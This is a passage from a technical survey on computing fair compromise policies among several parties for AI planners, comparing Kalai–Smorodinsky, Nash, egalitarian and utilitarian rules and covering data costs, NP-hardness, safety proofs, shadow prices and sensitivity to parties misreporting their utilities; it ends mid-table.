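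2. For each objective, test a design that might be Pareto optimal and have a very bad score on that objective. These tests estimate the nadir, which consists of the worst score on each objective among Pareto-optimal designs. It serves as the disagreement point.
3. Test the design whose lowest share could be highest, on an optimistic reading of the model.

With n objectives, a cycle takes 2n + 1 tests. For six objectives that's 13, so a budget of 78 tests covers six cycles. Only six of those tests are spent searching for the compromise.

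Their main algorithm chooses each test without dividing the budget this way. It draws many random versions of the objectives that fit the results so far, finds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of each, and measures how spread out these solutions are. It then chooses the test with the largest expected reduction in this spread. Each random version has its own ideal point, so uncertainty about the best cases adds to the spread. The candidates for the next test always include the most promising design for each objective, so the algorithm can return to a best case whenever more information about it would help most.

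Binois and colleagues used four problems:

| Problem | Settings to choose | Objectives | Tests (initial + chosen by the algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2, a standard test function | 5 | 4 | 10 + 60 |
| Six altered copies of another test function | 6 | 6 | 12 + 78 |
| Training a neural network to read handwritten digits | 6 | 8 | 50 + 50 |
| Matching a simulation of a building's occupants to real data | 13 | 9 | 100 + 100 |

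They ran each of the two artificial problems, whose exact solutions they knew, ten times. The main algorithm came much closer to the exact solutions than the simpler one, and a couple of runs found the exact solution. A method that tries to cover the whole frontier did worse than random testing on the four-objective problem, though it was more competitive with six objectives. That method wasn't designed to find a compromise, so its poor result mainly shows that a good approximation of the whole frontier can still be poor near the point the parties want.

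On the six-objective problem, they also tried keeping only two objectives at a time and mapping the frontier for those. The best compromises did better on those two than the six-objective solution did, but on average lost more on the other four.

The two realistic problems are weaker evidence, because nobody knows their exact solutions. On the neural network, the lowest share rose by only about 1%, because the nadir was so bad that most networks were already close to the ideal point by comparison. On the building simulation, the algorithm clearly improved on the initial designs. Of the 400 designs tested in all versions of that experiment, only 55 were worse than another design on every objective, so the frontier would have ruled out very few.

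The shares in the building problem were least uncertain when the designers set some of the disagreement values themselves, for example by limiting an error to 30%. Binois and colleagues suggest that the nadir may have been the hardest thing to learn. Parties who already know what they'd get without a deal don't need to estimate it. For those who don't know, *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) describes an estimate that scores each party's best policy for all the other parties and takes the worst result for each party. This needs no additional solver calls, but with three or more parties it can be too high or too low.

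Binois and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that replaces scores with ranks, such as being in the top 10% of all designs. This is similar to the policy ranking that Alamdari and colleagues use. The best possible rank is known in advance, so the algorithm doesn't need to search for best cases. But it has to estimate how all the designs are distributed, and describing the same settings on a different scale can change the result.

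### Later applications

In *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* (2026), Jiang, Huang and Li make a similar case for computing one point. They look for the design closest to an estimated ideal point, a rule that differs from Kalai–Smorodinsky and depends on the objectives' units. They repeated each experiment 30 times, with 200 tests per run. On seven problems, six with five objectives and one with four, their method always got closest to the ideal point, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also beat each rival on at least three of the seven in how well all the tested designs covered the frontier. Its advantage was small with three objectives and much larger with ten.

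Jiang and colleagues didn't compare their method with Binois and colleagues' algorithm. They tried minimizing the largest gap to the ideal point, which is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if every objective has the same range. This generally did worse than minimizing the distance, but their measures don't reward equal shares. They also found that setting the ideal point too optimistically did no harm. This doesn't carry over to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when the errors differ between parties, because a party's best case determines how much it gets.

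Han and colleagues apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to prediction models that serve several groups. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and each group's best case is the most accurate model for that group alone. In one example, they predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. Age is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the largest shortfall from a group's best case gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline, but gives white workers −74%, meaning their predictions are worse than the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both groups 57%.

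In 26% of Han and colleagues' 400 comparisons of two groups across US states, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. To find the solutions, they traced the whole frontier by trying 10,001 weightings for each comparison, which is easy with two groups. With ten groups, even varying the weights in steps of one hundredth would require about 4.3 trillion weightings. They leave computing the leximin version efficiently to future work.

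Economists have applied the rule to trade between sellers and buyers. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) uses a linear program to find the solution for one seller and one buyer. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) treats all the buyers as one side and proves that the rule always achieves at least 50% of the largest possible total benefit. The lottery over best cases gives a similar guarantee for any number of parties, n, if gains are never negative. Each party gets at least 1/n of its best case, so the total is at least 1/n of the maximum, which is also 50% for two parties but only 10% for ten.

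## What else drives the cost: data, restrictions on policies and proof

The comparisons so far are mostly about computing time, and they assume that the planner knows how the world works and may use lotteries. Without those assumptions, the advantage of computing one policy can shrink or disappear. With ten parties, a planner that has to learn from data needs only about three times as much data to prepare for every possible set of party weights as to prepare for one. If the parties rule out lotteries, or want every individual outcome to be fair, finding even one policy can be NP-hard. The advantage is clearest when someone has to prove that the policies are safe, because each policy needs its own proof.

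### One dataset for every weighting

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a planner has to estimate them by trying actions and recording which state comes next. In a drug supply chain, or even a detailed simulation of one, these trials can take far more resources than the planning.

Wang works out how many trials a planner needs if it has a simulator that can start in any state with any action. For one reward function, the number has to grow as SAH³/ε². Here ε is the loss of utility the parties will tolerate, and H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter (10 if each step's rewards count for 10% less than the previous step's). To be ready for every weighted sum of n known reward functions, the planner needs more trials by a factor of about

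min{S, 1 + ln n}.

The bound is 3.3 for ten parties and 14.8 for a million, and it never exceeds 10 in a model with only 10 states. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to the number of parties. Wang also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case.

The factor is small because the same data can be used for many weightings. Wang replaces the infinitely many weighted sums with a finite list of plain averages, each taken over k of the n parties' reward functions, with repeats allowed. With 80 state-action pairs, every weighted sum has an average of 289 functions that is within 0.1 of it at every pair, however many parties there are. The list has at most nᵏ entries, and the data needed to estimate all of them accurately at once grows with the logarithm of that number, k × ln n. A single very fine list would still add a large factor, so the full proof combines a series of increasingly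 fine ones. The factor is capped at S because, with about S times the data needed for one reward, the planner's estimated model is good enough to plan for any reward function.

The guarantee covers all weightings and all starting states at once, including weights the parties choose after seeing the results, so developers can collect the data first and let the parties negotiate later. If data is the main expense, agreeing on weights in advance saves ten parties about 70% of it. The reduction in computing time can be much larger, by a factor of thousands.

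However, Wang's planner returns a policy only for the weighting someone requests. Each request takes another planning run, and Wang doesn't count the computing time. Parties who want to map the whole frontier would still have to make an enormous number of requests.

The theorem also covers only weighted sums. The egalitarian and Nash methods call the solver only on weighted sums, so they can reuse one dataset, but they also need further estimates of what each party gets from each policy. The planner must also already have every party's reward table. If it has to learn the rewards from people, it needs data from each party, and the total amount of data grows at least in proportion to n.

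Many real systems have no simulator, only records of past operation. A power grid's records contain few examples of actions its operators avoided, which a new policy might take. *AETDICE*, a 2026 method for learning from fixed datasets, treats this mismatch between old data and new policies as a central difficulty. Even with a simulator, Wang's formula is better for comparing growth rates than for planning a budget, since one constant in the proof is above a million.

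### Data for one nonlinear rule

A planner can also learn a policy for one nonlinear rule without estimating the transition probabilities. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, estimate which small changes would improve its score, and make those changes. They suit models with too many states to list. With several parties, the best changes depend on the parties' current utilities. The Nash rule, for example, weights each party by 1/gᵢ. Errors in the estimated utilities therefore also affect which changes the method makes.

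*Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Guidobene, Benedetti and Arapovic, 2025) reduces these errors by reusing earlier estimates. The method occasionally runs a large batch of trials. In between, it uses small batches to estimate only how the direction has changed since the last step, which is less noisy than estimating it from scratch. The table shows how the amount of data grows under the paper's assumptions.

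| Goal | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that small changes barely improve | n⁴/ε⁴ | n³/ε³ |
| A policy close to the best | n⁶/ε³ | n⁵/ε² |

The second row requires a concave rule and a sufficiently flexible policy. Under its last formula, going from 10 parties to 20 multiplies the data needed by 32. Under Wang's formula, the same change adds only 21%, even though Wang's result covers every weighting.

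This doesn't show that one nonlinear rule needs more data than all the linear ones, because the powers of n are upper limits for particular methods, and a better method might need less. These limits also don't include the number of states, while Wang's formula is proportional to it and so is useless for a model with billions of states. As with the Nash method's solver calls, the growth is slower if the parties allow the same error per party instead of the same total error, falling from n⁵/ε² to n³/ε².

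Guidobene and colleagues also measured the growth in data on a simulated server that chooses which of 8 to 64 queues to serve. Their rule favours the worst-served queues more strongly than the Nash rule. The data needed grew roughly as n⁴/ε³, so doubling the number of queues took about 16 times as much data. But extra queues also add states and actions to the model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more parties. The true optimum was also unknown, so they used the best score from their own runs instead.

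### Guarantees for overlapping groups

People usually belong to several groups at once, such as an age group and a profession. Twenty overlapping groups can produce up to about a million combinations of memberships, and learning a separate policy for each would leave hardly any data for most of them.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show how to avoid this for a language model that chooses among a few candidate answers. Each user compares two answers once. The method keeps one lottery over answers for each group, gives each user a mixture of their groups' lotteries, and updates those lotteries after the user's comparison. With enough users, no group would on average strongly prefer any single fixed lottery to what its members receive.

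The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If that share is 1%, the total number of users needed is 50 times what it would be at 50%. The computation per user grows at most in proportion to the number of groups.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. They divided the satisfaction each group could get from its own best lottery by the satisfaction it got. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that learns one lottery for everyone. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random gave 1.12. The standard method raised average satisfaction at the expense of several groups.

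These groups have much less to bargain over than the parties to a power-grid policy, because different people can receive different answers. If everyone must share one policy, no amount of data can give each group its favourite.

### Why the easy programs need lotteries

The linear programs for single rules work because any average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. If the parties ban randomized policies, only the corners of the polytope of occupancy measures are left, and the planner has to search among them.

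There are good reasons to ban random choices. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) points out that they make a system's behaviour hard to reproduce and debug. Random choices are also unpopular in medicine, and a manufacturer normally wants every copy of a product to have the same design.

Suppose an AI system handles five types of request, which make up 11%, 13%, 17%, 26% and 33% of the total. It must settle each request in favour of one of two parties, and the parties want equal shares. If the policy can be random, the system can toss a coin for every request. Otherwise it must settle all requests of the same type in favour of the same party, so the planner has to divide the five percentages into two sets that each add up to 50. Here 17 + 33 and 11 + 13 + 26 work, but with 60 types there are more than 10¹⁸ divisions to consider.

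Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Delgrange and colleagues use this construction to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy based only on the current state can reach a given utility vector. This holds even with two parties, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of parties. In this example, it does come from requiring an exact answer, since standard methods can quickly find a division within one percentage point of the most equal one.

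NP-hard problems can also be manageable in practice. Delgrange and colleagues wrote the problem as a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to a commercial solver. Their test models often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic policies, but they approximated the frontier for 13 benchmarks, including models with tens of thousands of states.

When the menu is short, banning lotteries makes the computation easier but can leave the parties worse off. In the running example, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would then all choose the compromise d, and the lowest gain under the egalitarian rule would fall from 2.14 to 1.

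Parties who dislike lotteries may be willing to take turns. The earlier example has one state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues show that alternating between the first two actions can beat always choosing the third. If each step's rewards count for 10% less than the previous step's, alternating gives the parties totals of 15.8 and 14.2, while always choosing the third gives them 10 each. Taking turns works for repeated decisions, but not for one-time decisions such as where to build a dam.

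The problem can be hard even with lotteries if the parties' goals depend on the past. Suppose each of 20 villages cares only about whether an engineer visits it at least once. The AI must remember which villages have had a visit, and there are about a million possibilities. Delgrange and colleagues report that checking a utility vector for goals of this kind is NP-hard when the number of goals can grow, even with randomization, but takes polynomial time when that number is fixed. The earlier results for single rules avoid this problem because they assume that the states already contain everything that affects the rewards.

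### Fairness on average or every time

All four rules use expected utilities, so they can accept a coin toss that leaves one party with nothing whichever way it lands. Parties might instead want the AI to maximize the average fairness of each outcome, much as one method in the traffic-junction test maximized the expected minimum.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example much like this one:

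| Policy | Possible outcomes | Product of expected utilities | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.16 |

The usual Nash rule selects the coin toss, but a planner that maximizes the expected product would choose the compromise. The distinction doesn't matter for the utilitarian rule, as *gTLO* (2022) notes for weighted sums in general, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

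Maximizing expected welfare is much harder than maximizing the welfare of expected utilities. Suppose an AI system hands out a series of items, each to one party, and each party's utility is the total value of the items it receives. A lottery over divisions can't raise the expected product of the parties' utilities above the product for the best single division, because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it. The planner therefore has to search for the best deterministic division.

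When two parties place the same value on each item, the most equal split gives the largest product, so finding it is the same problem as dividing the five types of request. Fan and colleagues prove that, in general, it is NP-hard even to get within a certain constant factor of the best Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean (the nth root of the product). The problem can be solved efficiently if the planner instead maximizes the Nash welfare of expected utilities.

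The AI may also need a memory. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of n parties, chosen at random, gets a point. The AI then gives a point to every party except one of its choice. If it remembers who got the first point, it can leave that party out, so everyone has one point and the geometric mean is 1. If it sees only the current state, it has to guess. A wrong guess leaves one party with nothing and makes the geometric mean zero, so the expected geometric mean is 1/n.

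The AI doesn't need memory when the objective depends only on the parties' expected utilities. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites a proof that policies based only on the current state and time can reach every Pareto-optimal utility vector. To maximize expected welfare, however, the AI has to track what each party has received so far. If each party's total could take ten values, ten parties would have ten billion possible combinations of totals for every state, which would bring back the exponential growth that one-point methods avoid.

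Fan and colleagues' learning method doesn't list these combinations. It tracks what each party has gained so far, estimates what each would gain after each possible action, and picks the action whose combined past and future gains give the highest welfare. The estimates converge, but the resulting policy may not be optimal. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights the researchers found. No set of weights made the taxi serve every route. Learning slowed as they added routes.

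If a system makes many small decisions over several years, luck often evens out, so each party's actual utility is close to its expected utility. The difference between actual and expected utility matters more for large, one-off decisions, or when a lottery picks one policy and the parties have to keep it.

A less demanding option is to keep expected utilities but limit the risk of bad outcomes. Chatterjee and colleagues show that for long-run averages, a planner can check in polynomial time whether a policy meets a set of expected utilities and also has a probability of, say, 95% of giving every party its agreed minimum at once. If each party's minimum has its own probability instead, their algorithm takes time exponential in the number of parties. So the parties can save a lot of computation by agreeing on a single probability that all the minimums are met together.

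### Proving that the policies are safe

In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, a verifier has to prove that an AI system meets its safety specification, which is a different task from finding a policy. For a known deterministic policy, computing each party's utility takes polynomial time, even when it's NP-hard to decide whether a suitable policy exists. But each proof could still take a long time for a realistic model, so the number of policies that need one matters.

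Luo and Pappas prove that a lottery for n parties needs at most n deterministic policies under any rule that favours a gain for one party when nobody else loses. The chosen outcome is then on a flat face of the frontier with at most n − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, it is a mixture of at most n corners of that face, just as any point in a triangle is a mixture of its three corners. In the running example, the utilitarian solution uses one policy, the Nash solution two, and the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions three each.

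If each policy in a lottery has at most a 1% chance of causing a collision, then so does the lottery. But such a guarantee doesn't always hold for the single randomized policy that gives the parties the same utilities. Suppose one policy always passes obstacles on the left, another always on the right, and the specification forbids changing sides. A lottery between the two is safe because the vehicle follows the same policy throughout. A single policy that chooses a side at random at each obstacle would break the rule. The single randomized policy therefore needs its own proof, even when the lottery is known to be safe.

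Every policy in the lottery has to pass. If each of ten policies has an independent 90% chance of passing, there's only a 35% chance that all ten will. After a failure, the planner has to search again without the rejected policy. That's easy if the policy failed because it broke a linear limit on the occupancy measure, such as a cap on how often the system uses a certain action. Otherwise the new search may no longer be a linear program.

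Verifying a whole frontier could take far longer. With 20 two-way decisions and ten parties, the frontier can have up to 431,910 corners. At one hour per proof, verifying them all would take up to 49 years of computing, compared with ten hours for the policies in one lottery. The parties could instead choose a point on the frontier first and verify only the policies it needs, which would also take ten hours. They would need the longer computation only if they insisted on having every option verified before choosing.

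The parties may also want proof that the planner applied their rule correctly. For the utilitarian rule, the planner can publish a table that gives, for each state, an upper limit on the combined reward any policy can earn from there. Anyone can check the table by confirming that, for every state and action, the immediate combined reward plus the expected discounted limit for the next state is no higher than the current state's limit. A model with 20 states and 4 actions needs 80 checks. If the policy's score equals the limit for the starting state, no policy can do better. The same test works for the egalitarian and Nash solutions, using their final party weights. Proving that a map of the frontier is complete would require a similar table for every face.

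All of these proofs depend on the world model. Suppose the experts have two candidate models of a power grid and want the policy with the best worst-case result across both. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding such a policy is NP-hard, even when the policy can randomize and there is only one reward function. The linear program fails because a policy has a different occupancy measure in each model, and the constraint that both measures come from the same policy isn't linear. Checking a proposed policy is still easy because it takes only one evaluation in each model.

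## What the solver reveals about sensitivity, and what it leaves out

The party weights that prove a policy optimal also put a bound on what any other policy could offer the parties. Under the egalitarian rule, they show how the outcome would respond to a small change in one party's claim. The planner has already computed the weights, so this information requires no further solver calls.

The information is local, though. A slightly different party weight, a failed safety proof or a revised disagreement point can change the outcome a lot, and the weights may not indicate this beforehand. The planner can test for such changes by solving the problem again, which usually takes far fewer calls than mapping the frontier.

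### Limits on every alternative

The Nash method stops when no policy scores more than n with party weights of 1/gᵢ, where gᵢ is party i's gain. The Nash solution always passes this test. To see why, imagine moving a small share of the probability from the Nash lottery to an alternative with gains hᵢ. At first, the sum of logarithms changes at the rate

h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ + … + hₙ/gₙ − n.

If this were positive, a small enough move would increase the product of gains, which is impossible because the Nash solution has the largest product. So for every feasible alternative, the ratios hᵢ/gᵢ add up to at most n. *Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) uses this argument to prove the inequality for any convex set of outcomes. Geometrically, the whole feasible set lies on one side of a plane that touches it at the Nash point.

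In the running example the inequality is

h_A/4.44 + h_B/2.67 + h_C/1.33 ≤ 3.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives an equivalent version in which the parties' percentage changes can't add up to more than zero. For instance, moving from the Nash to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome gives A 1% more and C 12.5% more, but B 16% less.

The inequality also caps each party's best case. If no party may end up below disagreement, the other ratios are at least zero, so party i can't get more than n × gᵢ. The caps for A, B and C are 13.3, 8 and 4, and their true maxima are 12, 6 and 4, so the cap is exact for C and loose for the others. Every policy in the Nash lottery lies on the plane, as *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) notes for lotteries in general. Policy c is in the lottery and gives A and B nothing, so it reaches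 C's cap. Policies a and b fall below the plane because their ratios sum to 2.7 and 2.25, not 3.

Earlier steps of the Nash method can tighten the caps. At any lottery, a party's largest possible gain is at most its current gain times the solver's best score. The equal lottery over all four policies gives B a cap of 2.25 × 3.31 = 7.45, which is lower than the cap of 8 from the final step. The planner needs one solver call per party to find the true maxima.

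Ebadian and colleagues show that there is a cap for groups too: no alternative can give all k members of a group more than n/k times their Nash gains. With three parties, A and B can't both get more than 1.5 times their Nash gains. The most they can both get is 1.23 times, from a lottery between a and b.

The parties can also bound how much total utility the Nash rule gives up. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) proves that the loss is at most (n − 1)/n of the largest possible sum, or 67% for three parties. The caps in the example give a tighter bound. No point under the plane has a sum above 13.3, and the Nash sum is 8.44, so the loss is at most 37%, though the actual loss is 30%.

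The loss can be much smaller. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained agents from recorded data to reach three goals in a simple maze. The agent trained to maximize total return scored 0.086 on that measure. The agent trained for the Nash objective scored 0.082 and divided its visits almost equally among the goals.

### Shadow prices

Under the egalitarian rule, each party's final weight is a shadow price, the rate at which the guaranteed gain rises if that party relaxes its claim slightly. In the running example, the weights are 3/28 for A, 10/28 for B and 15/28 for C. With these weights, no lottery has a weighted average gain above 15/7.

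Suppose that C agrees to accept t less than the others. If A and B get c, then C gets at least c − t, and the weighted average is at least c − (15/28)t. This can't exceed 15/7, so

c ≤ 15/7 + (15/28)t.

A lottery over b, c and d reaches this limit as long as t is at most 3. A concession of 0.1 therefore raises the common level by 0.054, from 2.143 to 2.196. C ends up with 2.096, so it loses less than half of the 0.1 it conceded. The same concession from A would raise the level by only 0.011.

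If C concedes more than 3, the price drops from 0.54 to 0.25 because the lottery no longer includes policy c. At a concession of 4, A and B get 4 each, C gets nothing, and the price falls to zero. Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, describes the general pattern, in which the optimum rises along straight segments, each less steep than the last, as a limit is relaxed. A local price can therefore overestimate the benefit of a large concession but never underestimate it.

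The solver can also show how much relaxing a limit on the policy itself would help. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions under limits on delay, text length and the amount of data it searches. Each limit has a value equal to the extra accuracy that one more unit would allow. In a power grid, the parties could learn in the same way how much they would gain from slightly raising a cap on the use of one power station. If the cap has no effect on the chosen policy, its value is zero, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out that relaxing it slightly then changes nothing.

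### Corners with more than one price

Suppose again that party C consists of two organizations with identical interests and separate seats. The egalitarian outcome stays the same, but the shadow price of 0.54 now applies to the two jointly. The software may assign all of it to either organization or split it between them, and every division is a valid solution of the same linear program.

None of these divisions predicts what happens when one organization acts alone. If it relaxes its claim, the level doesn't rise, because the other organization still insists on the full amount. If it demands 0.1 more than the common level, the level falls by 0.054. The sensitivity is therefore 0 for relaxing the claim and 0.54 for tightening it. Ho proves that, in general, the sensitivity to relaxing a limit is the lowest value among all the valid solutions, and the sensitivity to tightening it is the highest.

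Standard software has often reported only one of these solutions. In Ho's example, which minimizes a cost subject to three requirements, a commercial program gave the first requirement a shadow price of zero. Lowering that requirement had no effect on the cost, but raising it by 0.1 increased the cost by 1.8, or 18 per unit.

For a lottery over a menu, there is a simple check for whether the prices are unique. *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* (2020) cites a proof that they are when the solution is "non-degenerate", which here means the lottery includes as many policies as there are parties getting exactly the common level. The running example passes, with three policies and three parties. If two organizations replace C, it fails, because there are four parties but still only three policies. Finding each missing price then takes up to one more linear program.

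The parties' gains are always unique, so the Nash weights are too. But the rate at which two parties can trade may depend on which of them gains. If C's gain is held fixed, the Nash weights imply that A can gain at most 0.375/0.225 = 1.67 points for each point B gives up. The Nash point lies on an edge where two faces of the frontier meet, and on the face towards policy a, A gains only 1.33 points per point. In the other direction, A has to give up 3.33 points for B to gain one.

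The planner can find these rates without solver calls by running one step of Li and colleagues' search. In a model with 20 states and 4 actions, this step requires evaluating 60 neighbouring policies.

### Jumps under the utilitarian rule

When every party has a weight of 1, the utilitarian solution is policy a, which gives the parties (12, 0, 0). Lowering A's weight to 0.6 doesn't change the outcome. Policies a and d tie at a weight of 4/7 (about 0.571), since 12 × 4/7 = 5 × 4/7 + 3 + 1. Just below that weight, the outcome jumps to (5, 3, 1), and below 0.4 it jumps again to (0, 6, 0).

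Park and colleagues prove that the best combined score is a continuous, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so at 4/7 it changes slope but doesn't jump. Someone watching only the score would see nothing unusual while A lost seven points. Changing A's weight also gives the parties little control, because A gets only 12, 5 or 0. At exactly 4/7, however, every lottery between a and d is optimal, and the planner may return any of them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* makes the same criticism of weighted sums.

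In this case, a planner can locate the first jump with two solver calls. The first call, with A's weight at 0.5, returns policy d. Policies a and d score equally when A's weight is 4/7, and a second call at that weight confirms that no other policy scores higher. If one did, the planner would compare a with that policy instead and repeat the test. When the model is small enough for a linear program, the planner can find the answer by solving one extra program, even at a corner where the usual software output is unreliable. *An Algorithm for the Separation-Preserving Transition of Clusterings* (2020) describes the method.

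The outcomes of the other rules usually change smoothly. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) argues that when two parties divide a good, the egalitarian and Nash outcomes change continuously with the disagreement point and the parties' utilities. These changes can still be large, and continuity doesn't help if a policy becomes unavailable.

### When a policy changes or fails verification

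Suppose new data shows that policy a is worth 10 to party A, not 12. The Nash outcome doesn't change, since a isn't in the lottery. It wouldn't change for any value up to 13.3, because a would still score no more than 3. So for policies that serve only one party, the caps also show how far off the estimates can be before the Nash outcome changes.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves from (4.5, 2.25, 1.5) to (4, 2.4, 1.6). Party A's best case is now smaller, so an equal share of it is worth less. The new lottery uses d 80% of the time and c 20%, and never uses a. A policy that the AI will never follow can still affect what everyone gets, so the developers need an accurate estimate of its value.

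Losing a policy is different from misjudging one. If d fails verification, the Nash outcome falls to (4, 2, 1.33), an equal lottery over the other three. A loses 10% of its gain, B loses 25% and C loses nothing, so the product of gains drops by 32%. If c fails instead, the outcome is (5, 3, 1) and the product drops by only 5%. The solver's scores don't show this difference, because c and d both score exactly 3. Their probabilities, 1/9 and 8/9, are only a rough guide to how hard each would be to replace.

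To find out whether a policy in the lottery has a good substitute, the planner has to remove it and solve again. Testing every policy this way takes at most n reruns, because the lottery needs at most n policies. It makes sense to do this before the proofs start, so that the planner can first verify any policy with no good substitute.

### Moving the disagreement point

The utilitarian solution does not depend on the disagreement point. The table shows how the other three solutions change under two different disagreement points. In the first, party C could get 0.5 without a deal. In the second, parties that reach no deal pick one of themselves at random to choose its favourite policy, which gives them (4, 2, 1.33) on average.

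| Rule | Original: (0, 0, 0) | C can get 0.5 | Random party chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (2.14, 2.14, 2.14) | (1.88, 1.88, 2.38) | (4.25, 2.25, 1.58) |
| Nash | (4.44, 2.67, 1.33) | (3.89, 2.33, 1.67) | (4.44, 2.33, 1.48) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.5, 2.25, 1.5) | (4.13, 2.07, 1.70) | (4.5, 2.25, 1.5) |

In the first case, C gains under every rule. William Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that the best-known rules all respond this way, and Bossert names these three among them. Bossert also discusses a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain. The results in the table meet it in this case, since A and B both lose.

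For the egalitarian rule, we can use the shadow prices to calculate the effect of changing a party's disagreement utility without running the solver again, as long as the change is small enough for the price to hold. C's shadow price is 0.54, so raising its disagreement utility by 0.5 lowers the common gain by 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 and leaves C 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23 better off.

The random fallback almost doubles A's utility under the egalitarian rule but has no effect under Kalai–Smorodinsky. It gives every party a third of its best case, so the disagreement point moves straight towards the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, where everyone gets 37.5%. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterizes weighted egalitarian rules using a similar property, that moving the disagreement point towards the solution shouldn't change the solution. The result depends on how the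 parties' fallback positions compare, so those differences probably deserve more effort than the general level.

Errors in the disagreement point don't necessarily cancel out. In Kapeller and Steinerberger's two-party example, where disagreement gives (0.2, 0.1), the Nash outcome is at a corner, (1, 0.5). Raising the second party's disagreement utility by 0.1 moves the outcome to (0.9, 0.55), but lowering it by 0.1 changes nothing. When the disagreement point shifts by 0.1 in a random direction, the first party therefore loses about 0.035 in utility on average, compared with about 0.001 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

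### Scales and split parties

Only the utilitarian and egalitarian outcomes depend on the parties' units. Under the utilitarian rule, A's scale could shrink by up to 43% before the policy switched from a to d. Any change of scale affects the egalitarian outcome. If A's numbers were 10% higher, its true utility would fall from 2.14 to 1.97.

Li and colleagues see this as an argument for computing the whole frontier, because rescaling a party's rewards doesn't change which policies are efficient. But someone still has to choose a policy from the frontier, and if they choose by adding or comparing utilities, the choice again depends on how each party's rewards are scaled.

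The Nash rule is sensitive to the list of parties instead, because a party that splits in two counts twice. Splitting has the same effect as doubling the party's weight in a weighted Nash solution. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines this solution for any set of party weights, and equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. In the running example, C would gain 50% by splitting, A 35% and B 12.5%, but the original solution doesn't show this.

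Checking a split can take as little as one solver call, though. When C splits, the best lottery over the two policies already in use puts 1/3 on c and 2/3 on d, and one call with the new weights confirms that no other policy does better. When A splits, the planner also has to bring in policy a, so it needs at least one more call.

### Misreported utilities

Suppose party A understates how much it likes the compromise, reporting that d is worth 4 when its true value is 5. Under the egalitarian rule, A's true utility rises from 2.14 to 2.61, because the lottery must pick d more often to bring A's reported gain up to the common level. A's true utility also rises under Nash, from 4.44 to 4.80, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky, from 4.50 to 4.94.

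The effect of exaggerating varies more between rules. If party A reports that policy a is worth 13 rather than 12, it gains 0.18 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and nothing under Nash. The utilitarian rule is the easiest to manipulate, because party B gets its favourite policy every time if it reports that policy b is worth more than 12.

For small misreports under the egalitarian rule, the planner can calculate the temptation from numbers it already has. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) gives a formula for how the optimum responds to a small error in any of the program's data. If a party with weight w understates a policy that the lottery uses with probability p, the common level falls by w × p for each point of understatement. But the party also receives p points that it didn't report. Its net benefit is therefore

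p × (1 − w) per point.

For policy d, with p = 3/7, the predicted gain per point of understatement is 0.38 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.20 for C. Party A gains the most because its weight is the lowest, so its understatement hardly lowers the common level. If A understates by 0.1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.038, and the exact gain is 0.039. For a full point, it predicts 0.38, but the exact gain is 0.47.

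If a party's reports are true, these calculations show how much it could gain by lying, but no number of solver calls can show whether it has lied.

### How many extra solver calls each check needs

When a change is too large for local information, the planner has to apply the rule again, but it can start from the policies it already has. It finds the best lottery over them, makes one solver call to look for a better policy, adds the result to the set, and repeats until nothing improves. In the table, "rerun" means this whole procedure.

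| Change to test | Rule | Extra solver calls |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in a disagreement utility, scale or reported utility | Egalitarian | None, if the shadow prices are unique |
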